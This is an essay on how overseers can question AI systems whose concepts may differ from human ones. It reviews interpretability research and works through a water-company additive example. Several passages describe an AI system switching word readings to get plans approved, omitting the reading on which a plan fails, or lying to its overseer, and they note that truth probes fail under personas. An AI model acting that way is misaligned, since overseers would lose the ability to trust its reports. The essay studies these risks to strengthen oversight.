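In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured activations after a model had read something. They fitted a probe for factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" A probe like this might track only the answer that the instructions call for, so they included examples in which the user announces an "opposite day" and asks for wrong answers.

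They then replayed ready-made conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. For each question, the researchers subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. The total stayed positive for general questions, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The accuracy of the model's answers followed a similar pattern:

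| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

In another conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores alternated depending on which copy was speaking. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model was playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so it may be stronger in more capable systems. The results for chakras are easier to interpret than those for consciousness, because people disagree about questions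 such as "Do you experience qualia?"

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models roles that come closer to an ontology shift, including historical figures such as Darwin, whose contemporaries accepted things that science has since dropped. One test statement was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", about the medium that physicists once thought light needed. After training on 300 answers in each character's voice, Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity about 98 per cent of the time.

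On a truth scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training raised the score of falsehoods from the character's era by only 0.05, and the model defended such claims 14 per cent of the time when challenged. A more intensive method of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62 per cent of the time.

So a model can talk about the aether much as a Victorian physicist would, while the output of a probe for what is true today changes little. The model is then like Kuhn's historian, who learns Aristotle's vocabulary without accepting his physics. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that truth probes often fail when a prompt gives a model a persona at odds with the facts, so an overseer could not rely on the probe to work for every role.

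One reason probes fail is that several directions can fit the same labelled examples. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fitted probes to Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. A probe fitted to one kind worked well on the others. But these probes did little better than chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Given one honest and one dishonest answer, they would have ranked the honest one higher about 55 per cent of the time. Their training data had not separated two properties that differed in these new cases. A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together worked on all of them.

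These experiments show that the meaning of a probe's score can change with the context, even if the model's categories don't. They provide much less evidence about what happens when the categories do change. All of these models learned from human text, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the simple notion of "truth" found in such models as consistency with most of the training data. Training of this kind favors keeping human categories, because predicting what people write requires them. The largest model in these studies is also much less capable than the best systems of late 2026.

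### Features that split

A probe starts with a human concept and looks for it in a network. A *sparse autoencoder* starts with the activations and leaves people to name what it finds. It learns a list of directions, called a *dictionary*, and describes each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. I will call each direction in the dictionary a feature. In a common version, training minimises

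‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and each f is the strength of one feature, which can't be negative. The first part penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises the use of many features or strong ones, and λ sets how much this matters. A researcher then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "sports" or "German".

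The researcher also chooses how many features the dictionary has, and that number affects which features it contains. In 2023, researchers found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three features instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded text in base64. This is called *feature splitting*, and it raises the question of whether some dictionary size gives the network's real concepts, with none missing and none that can be divided further.

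Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones to test whether the smaller ones were missing anything. If a new feature improved the reconstruction, it contained something the smaller dictionary had left out. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. Of its 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller one.

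The researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features to see whether the features could be divided further. This second autoencoder described the feature for Albert Einstein as a combination of features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. A language model given only such descriptions picked out the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions, so these descriptions leave out a lot.

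Leask and colleagues give a simple example of how the training objective can create such combinations. In it, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination. If the "blue" and "square" directions are at right angles and each has length 1, the small dictionary needs a strength of 1 for each, or 2 in total. A single "blue square" feature, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is the same but the penalty is smaller, so training favours the combined feature even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

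Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another one is. "Digits in base64" would be active only when "base64" was, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both, even if the network uses both concepts. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, added a penalty for activating similar features together. This reduced splitting without making the reconstructions worse, which is further evidence that some of the splitting comes from the tool.

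A related problem is that a general feature can leave out some of the cases it should cover. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a dictionary with a feature for female names and a more specific one for "Lily". The penalty discourages using both, so the general feature can come to mean "female name except for Lily". Someone who took this as the network's own concept would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

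GPT-2 stayed the same while the researchers changed the dictionary, so none of this is an ontology shift. The changes are more like those in catalogues of human genes, whose totals depend partly on the curators' rules. They also need not prevent the kind of translation that Lang and Forré need. Adding up the features for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles gives a feature for "blue", and adding the "Lily" feature back fills the gap in female names. But an overseer can't determine a network's ontology from a dictionary alone. If two features together correspond to one human word, she needs other evidence before concluding that the network has found two candidates for what the word denotes.

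### Planets without forces

There is less reason to expect systems trained on physical data to use human categories, because their data include no descriptions in words. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. Given only the planets' positions, the network learned to predict the next ones, explaining more than 99.99 per cent of their variation.

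To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's theory, they trained it further to give the force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers then used a program to search for a formula that matched the network's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), multiplied by a constant. Three of the five didn't include distance at all.

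The test is harder than it looks because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. The Earth would follow nearly the same path if it were half as heavy. A network trained only on positions therefore has little basis for inferring the force on a planet, though it could still infer the acceleration. But this difficulty does not explain why the formulas differ so much, or why most of them leave out distance.

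Vafa and colleagues found something similar with Othello, a game in which players place discs on a board. They took a model that had learned to predict moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The question "How many black discs are there?" can have different answers for two such boards, even though a system that only has to predict the next move can treat them alike.

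*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result for planets depends on how researchers set up the network. The original setup divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals, and the network learned only roughly which were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. When given a long stretch of an orbit, the new network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When given only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces, as in Newton's theory.

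An overseer could translate between these two models for an ordinary orbit. If the ellipse is 2a across at its widest and the planet takes time T to go round, its acceleration at distance r from the star is 4π²a³/(T²r²). A network that represents only the ellipse therefore has enough information to answer questions about acceleration. It would be less help in predicting what happens when another star passes by, because the planet would no longer follow that ellipse.

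Different random starting settings can also lead to different theories. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many networks on the same physics problems, varying these settings. The networks tended to converge on similar theories as they saw more kinds of physical system, but they sometimes formed groups with different theories. On textbook problems, they tended to use one of two standard formulations of mechanics, the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian. But the researchers had designed the networks around these formulations, so this result is weaker evidence of what a system would invent by itself.

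The planet experiments are better evidence about unfamiliar ontologies than the studies of language models, because they show directly that accurate prediction does not require the variables we use. They don't show that the first network found a coherent alternative to those variables, and Vafa and colleagues think it relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks. Such rules could be worse for an overseer than an unfamiliar ontology, because a translation map needs a reasonably stable set of states to translate from.

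### Statements with a false presupposition or several readings

The statements about made-up cities also have false presuppositions. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" presupposes that Staakess exists, much as "How heavy is Vulcan?" presupposes that Vulcan exists. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad asked models to classify their statements by multiple choice, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, chose "false" too often. The rule that simple sentences with empty names are false would justify that answer for only half of the statements about made-up cities, because the other half contained "not".

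Dies and colleagues provide some evidence about words with several readings. They used a language model to look for patterns in the true statements that models had withdrawn. In 10 of the 21 models, one pattern was names that refer to more than one thing. For example, the statement that Lima is in the United States is true of Lima, Ohio, but false of the capital of Peru. In 12 models, a pattern was borderline descriptions such as "A violin is a string", which is true only if "string" means a stringed instrument. Rare words were a pattern in 15 models, so ambiguity is only part of the explanation.

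The scoring makes these results hard to interpret. The models could answer "true", "false" or "neither true nor false", but the researchers counted either of the last two as withdrawing a true statement. Under Field's rule, "neither" is the right answer about Lima if nothing in the context shows which city the speaker means. The scoring therefore doesn't distinguish a model that responds correctly to the ambiguity from one that makes a mistake about geography.

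A better test would let models say what their answer depends on. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026), a conceptual argument rather than an experiment, suggests a standard for this. An answer is *conditionally correct* if it follows from the facts together with a stated criterion. If someone asks which of two students should get a scholarship, a model could answer that one should get it if academic merit matters most, and the other if financial need does. Multiple-choice tests can't give credit for such an answer.

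A model that did well on Lima might still fail on the wax, because it could have learned about both cities from an atlas, and no atlas lists the things "object" might refer to. A closer test would train a model only on texts written before 1900, give it measurements of fast electrons, and ask whether an electron's mass changes with its speed. To do well, the model would have to distinguish two quantities that "mass" could now refer to, although none of its training texts did so.

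## How an overseer can handle a question with several readings

Even if a system could tell the two kinds of electron mass apart, someone would still have to decide which one to ask about. To compare the options, suppose a water company uses an AI system to run its network, and the system recommends a new additive that prevents rust. The manager doesn't want people to drink the additive, so she asks whether the tap water will be free of it.

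On its way through the pipes, the additive turns into another compound. If "the additive" means the compound that went in, the answer is yes, because none of it is left by the time the water reaches a tap. If it means the material that went in, whatever that has turned into, the answer is no. The company's earlier additives either reached the taps unchanged or didn't reach them at all, so the manager has never had to choose between these readings. She could follow any of five policies:

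| Policy | What the manager hears |
|---|---|
| Fix one reading in advance | "Yes", if the company has defined the additive as the compound that goes in |
| Ask for the answer on every reading | "Yes" for the original compound, "no" for what it turns into |
| Count a safety question as failed unless it passes on every reading | "Failed" |
| Choose the reading that serves the question's purpose | "No", if the point is to keep untested chemicals out of drinking water |
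| Learn the system's distinctions and ask a new question | The answer to the new question, such as whether the second compound is harmful |

### Fixing a reading, or asking for all of them

Fixing a reading in advance makes answers easy to compare and stops the system from choosing a reading that suits its plan. IUPAC's notation fixes the reading for lead by naming the sample, and the vote on Pluto fixed the meaning of "planet" for astronomers. But whoever wrote the definition may not have thought of the case that matters. If the company defines the additive by its chemical formula, the second compound gets through without anyone mentioning it. The manager can keep the definition and require the system to report when another reading would give a different answer.

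The overseer also has to know which reading applies. In an example from one response to the ELK report, people keep a bottle of moonshine in a vault. They have no separate word for moonshine, so they call it a bottle of water. A thief is going to swap it for real water. Suppose the system has adopted the stricter meaning of "water" that these people would choose if they learned more chemistry. Asked whether a bottle of water will still be in the vault, it answers "yes". The answer is true in the improved vocabulary, but the owners will misunderstand it.

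The same response describes a system that checks many readings. Its example is set in 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A lump of jadeite in the vault turns into nephrite, and the owners ask whether the jade is still there. The system works out its answer under each way people might later refine the word. If the answers differ, it adds a warning that its "yes" leaves out something the owners don't yet have the concepts to understand.

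That warning is better than a plain "yes", but the owners can't do much with it, and a more capable system would have to give such warnings more often. Where possible, the system should describe the difference by its effects, in words people already have: "The compound you put in will be gone, but something made from it will be in the water." It should leave out readings that don't change the answer, because the manager will soon stop reading a list that includes them.

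### Requiring a pass on every reading

The strict policy applies Field's rule to safety. A plan passes only if it counts as safe on every reading of the question, so the manager can reject a doubtful plan without first deciding what "additive" means.

The overseer has to word the question carefully. Suppose she asks, "Will there be any of the additive in the tap water?", and the system says "yes" only when that is true on every reading. It won't say "yes" here, because the original compound will be gone, and she could easily take the lack of a "yes" to mean that the water is safe. She needs to specify which answer counts as a pass and require that answer on every reading.

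The policy can also block good plans. Anyone who dislikes a plan can look for a far-fetched reading on which it fails, for example by counting water that once touched the additive as part of the additive. The condition that each candidate must have some support in how people use the word excludes readings like this, though people will disagree about some cases.

Blocking a plan isn't always safe either. If the company does nothing, its pipes go on rusting, and the answer to "Is it safe to leave the pipes alone?" may also be no on some reading. The policy would then rule out both options, and the manager would have to compare how they fail. The policy works best when a delay does little harm and a wrong approval would be much worse.

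### Why one passing reading is not enough

A more lenient manager might approve a plan if it passes on at least one reading. This invites the mistake that Fred made about the grape and the raisin, because answers that pass one at a time may not be true together. Suppose the second compound also prevents rust, and the manager asks a further question:

| Question | Original compound | Material that went in | Convenient reading each time |
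|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tap water be free of the additive? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Will the additive protect the pipes all the way to the taps? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last column describes an additive that protects the pipes all the way to the taps but never comes out of the taps. No single reading makes both answers true. The system can give such answers without intending to deceive anyone. If its training rewards plans that people approve, it may learn to use whichever reading gets approval.

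An example with invented numbers shows how much this freedom could matter. Suppose a plan has to pass ten questions that all contain the same word, which has two candidate readings. A bad plan has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each question on each reading.

- If someone fixes the reading in advance, the plan passes all ten questions with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.
- If the system chooses one reading and has to keep it, the probability is about 2 in 1,000.
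- If the system can choose again for every question, it passes each one with probability 3/4. The probability of passing all ten is then (3/4)¹⁰, or about 56 in 1,000.

Real answers would not be independent, but the comparison suggests that switching between readings is much more dangerous than being allowed to choose one. An overseer should therefore require readings to stay fixed across a series of questions. In terms of translation maps, if the system gives answers a₁, a₂, … to questions q₁, q₂, …, there must be a single acceptable map c for which

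Answer(qᵢ, c(s′)) = aᵢ for every i

This should hold for all the answers that someone will combine, even if they come from different conversations or different systems. Kuhn compares translating old science to translating literature. The same translator may render a term differently in different places, depending on what matters most to preserve in each passage. A reader may welcome this, but it would mislead a manager who draws one conclusion from ten answers. If the system has a good reason to change a reading, it should announce the change and answer the earlier questions again.

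Two questions can be read differently if nobody will combine their answers. When an accountant asks what the additive cost last year, he means by "the additive" whatever the supplier delivered, and this doesn't affect what the manager should mean when she asks about the taps.

### What the question is for

When usage supports two readings, the reason for asking the question may favour one of them. A New York court faced such a choice in 1818. State law required inspection of all fish oil sold in New York, to protect the public from contaminated oil. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and the inspector James Maurice tried to collect the penalty of $25 a barrel. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818* describes the trial, whose outcome depended on whether a whale is a fish.

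Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture in support. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history at Columbia, testified for Judd that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice.

Mitchill was right about whales, but the purpose of the law gave the jury little reason to adopt his classification, because someone who sells dirty oil cheats the buyer whichever animal the oil came from. A more scientific reading of a word isn't automatically the right one for interpreting a question or a law.

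The aftermath shows that a purpose can be unclear too. Judd asked for a new trial, but before Richard Riker, who had presided, ruled on the request, the legislature limited inspection to fish-liver oil. Riker took this as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused the request. His inference is reasonable, since legislators have less need to narrow a law that is already narrow. But these legislators may instead have changed the law to clarify their original purpose, because they thought the jury had misunderstood it.

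An AI system that chooses readings by purpose could make a similar mistake, or settle on a purpose that happens to favour its own plan. The manager has an advantage over the court because she can say what she wants to know. If she writes down "I am asking because nobody should drink a chemical we haven't tested" before she sees any answers, the second compound clearly counts.

### Learning distinctions that only the system makes

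The manager could also learn about the two compounds and ask about each by name. This is easy for her because chemists have already named both. It would be harder if the system made distinctions that people had never needed to describe.

There is some evidence that strong systems make such distinctions. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or familiar ones in a form that is harder to detect.

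Chess also provides evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that represented concepts new to human players. They tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. The players solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

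All four players did better on the new puzzles, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But each player worked through only 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases. If the puzzles were split evenly between phases, the smallest gain would be one more correct answer out of 16, and the largest would be five more out of 12. All four had the lessons, so we can't tell from the study how much they would have improved just by practising. Schut and colleagues also discuss one concept that the players learned and another that they did not.

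An overseer would probably find this harder than the grandmasters did, because they already knew chess extremely well and could show what they had learned by choosing a move, without putting it into words. Finding the concepts also took work. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version of the study, compares the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

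To ask about a new concept, an overseer needs a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They worry that a familiar label leads people to assume that a machine's concept matches their own. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new name would have been a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people call sentiment.

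One objection is that people can describe any new concept with the words they have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but they point out that it would be awkward to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". A short word also combines easily with others, as in "houseboat". For a single decision about an additive, a long description would work just as well, and more people would understand it. A new word is more useful to someone who asks about the same thing every week.

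To create such a word, researchers add it to a language model's vocabulary and train only its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word. In one experiment, Google's Gemma model scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word on the difference between its high-scoring and low-scoring answers. When they then asked for answers that were "extremely" whatever the new word meant, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The gap is small, partly because Gemma tends to give everything a 4.

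This experiment shows that the word affects what the model does, but an overseer would also want to know what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked a version of Gemma to explain its new words. They trained one word for each of seven kinds of answer, including flattering answers, wrong answers and answers of a single sentence. To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and looked at whether the model behaved in the same way. They measured how much of the gap each version closed between the model's usual answers and the examples that the word was trained on:

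| What the prompt contained | Average share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| A description based on the model's answers to a questionnaire | 83% |
| The best single synonym that the model gave | 39% |
| The first synonym that the model gave | 25% |

The descriptions did well on average but not every time. For answers that use the word "like" a lot, the new word closed the whole gap, while the description closed only 32 per cent of it.

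Some of the synonyms worked although they made no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these *machine-only synonyms*. One of the model's suggestions for single-sentence answers was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

An overseer who tested an explanation by giving it to a second AI model might therefore find that it works perfectly and still not know what it means. Testing it on a person would be better. She could use it to sort new cases and compare her answers with the system's, much as the grandmasters had to solve puzzles they hadn't seen. The seven kinds of answer were also all things that people could already describe, so the results don't show how well a model would explain a concept that people had never had.

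### Whether to approve, block or ask again

Asking another question takes time and money, so it isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the manager found her question about the additive on an old safety checklist whose author has left the company. The plan passes on every reading except the one that includes the compound the additive turns into. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the author's reason for worrying about additives applies to that compound.

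This is the chance that the difference between the readings matters for safety, not the chance that "additive" really denotes the second compound, because there may be no fact about that. She can find out whether the difference matters by asking separately about the second compound and having a laboratory test it.

Suppose that wrongly approving the plan costs 100, wrongly blocking it costs 5, and the laboratory test costs 1 and settles the matter. If p is the chance that the failing reading is the relevant one, the expected costs are:

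- approving now: 100p
- blocking now: 5(1 − p)
- asking first: 1

| Value of p | Approve | Block | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 |

When p is 10 per cent, asking is clearly best. Approving is best only if p is below 1 per cent, and blocking only if it is above 80 per cent. If she could not ask, she should approve the plan when p is below about 4.8 per cent and block it otherwise. If she required the plan to pass on every reading, she would block it at any value of p, which is too cautious when p is 0.5 per cent.

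These figures are for a test that is always right. If the test instead misses a fraction m of the cases in which the second compound is dangerous, but never raises a false alarm, the average loss from asking at p = 10 per cent is 1 + 10m. This is still lower than the average loss from blocking unless the test misses more than 35 per cent of dangerous cases.

Higher stakes make asking harder to justify. If the loss from a wrong approval is 10,000 rather than 100, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 1,000m, which is lower than the loss from blocking only if the test misses fewer than about one dangerous case in 300. A laboratory test might be that reliable. If the answer comes from the AI system that proposed the plan, m has to include the chance that the system is lying or only predicting what the manager would believe, and nobody can currently show that the chance is that small.

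### When there are too many readings

One ambiguous word is manageable, but ten words with two candidate interpretations each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 readings. No overseer would read that many answers. A computer could check all 1,024, but thirty such words would give more than a billion.

Some of these combinations may not be acceptable, because choosing a candidate for one word can determine the candidate for another, as with the two square roots of −1. If the ten words form five linked pairs, only 32 readings are left.

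Otherwise, the manager could have the system start from her preferred reading and change the reading of one word at a time. This takes 11 checks, including the starting point, but it misses a failure that appears only when two words change together. Checking every pair as well brings the total to 56. A random sample can easily miss rare failures. If a plan fails on one of the 1,024 readings, a sample of 100 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including that reading.

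The most useful report would give the smallest change in reading that turns a pass into a failure. The manager could then focus on one or two words and decide whether the difference matters to her.

### When the system supplies the list

All of this depends on the list of candidates, which may come from the AI system itself. Suppose the system tells the manager that "the additive" could mean either the active compound or the mixture of chemicals that arrives in the drum. Neither reaches the taps, so the plan passes on both readings. The manager would then approve it even under the strict policy, because the list omits the only reading on which the plan fails.

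The system might have done this deliberately, or its model might not represent the link between the second compound and the first. A longer list might still be missing a reading, so "it passes on every reading" means only that it passes on the readings someone has thought of.

The manager can ask chemists, or a separate AI system with no stake in the plan, to write their own lists. Two systems trained on similar data may overlook the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. She can also ask directly about people's health, since Christiano was optimistic because he thought hidden events matter only through consequences we can understand. The words for those consequences may also have several readings, but people have usually thought about them more carefully than about additives.

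Answers that seem absurd can reveal a reading the overseer has missed, much as baffling passages in Aristotle can show a historian that "motion" had a wider meaning. Max Planck's early papers on radiation baffled Kuhn until he realised that "energy element" did not yet mean an indivisible atom of energy. Before 1907, Planck used the phrase for a division he made only in thought, within a continuous range of energies. If the manager hears that the additive has vanished from the water but still protects the last metre of pipe, she should suspect that the word has been used in two ways. This only works if the system gives her enough answers to notice the conflict.

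The response to the ELK report suggests a way to rely less on the system's own list. If a word's history helps to fix its reference, as the causal theory holds, researchers who study a network's internals could look for when each of its terms first appears in training, record what the term seemed to stand for then, and use that record to interpret its later forms. For instance, if they knew that the next batch of data was about cats, they could watch for a new part of the network that recognises cats.

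For the water company, such a record might show that the network had a single feature for an additive before it was trained on data about chemical reactions, and that afterward it had one feature for the original compound and another that tracked the material through its changes. The manager would have evidence of both candidates even if the system never mentioned the second.

The proposal is only a partial remedy. A feature can appear to split because researchers used a larger dictionary, even though the network has not changed. A large, sudden change in the network could break the chain of interpretations. Tracking every term by hand would take too much time and money, so the proposal relies on training another AI system to do it. That system could make its own mistakes or copy those of the people who trained it.

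Even a perfect record would contain only the distinctions that the network had made. If the network never represented the link between the two compounds, no history of its features would reveal it. The record also can't show which features a human word could refer to, because that depends on how people use the word. It is still useful because it gives the overseer some evidence that doesn't depend on what the finished system reports.

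### A procedure for the overseer

1. Before asking, write down what the question is for and which answer would count as a pass.
2. Ask the system for the readings that would change the answer, and have it describe the difference by its effects. Get a second list from people or systems with no stake in the plan.
3. Remove any reading that ordinary usage does not support, and record the reason.
4. If the remaining readings agree, act on the answer, but check it again if a new candidate turns up.
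5. If they disagree, see whether the purpose of the question favours one of them.
6. If it doesn't, ask a narrower question, provided that this costs less than blocking the plan and the answer will be reliable enough for the stakes.
7. If no such question is available, compare the expected cost of approving the plan with the cost of blocking it, including any harm from doing nothing.
8. Record the chosen reading and use it for every question whose answer will be combined with this one. If the reading has to change, ask the earlier questions again.
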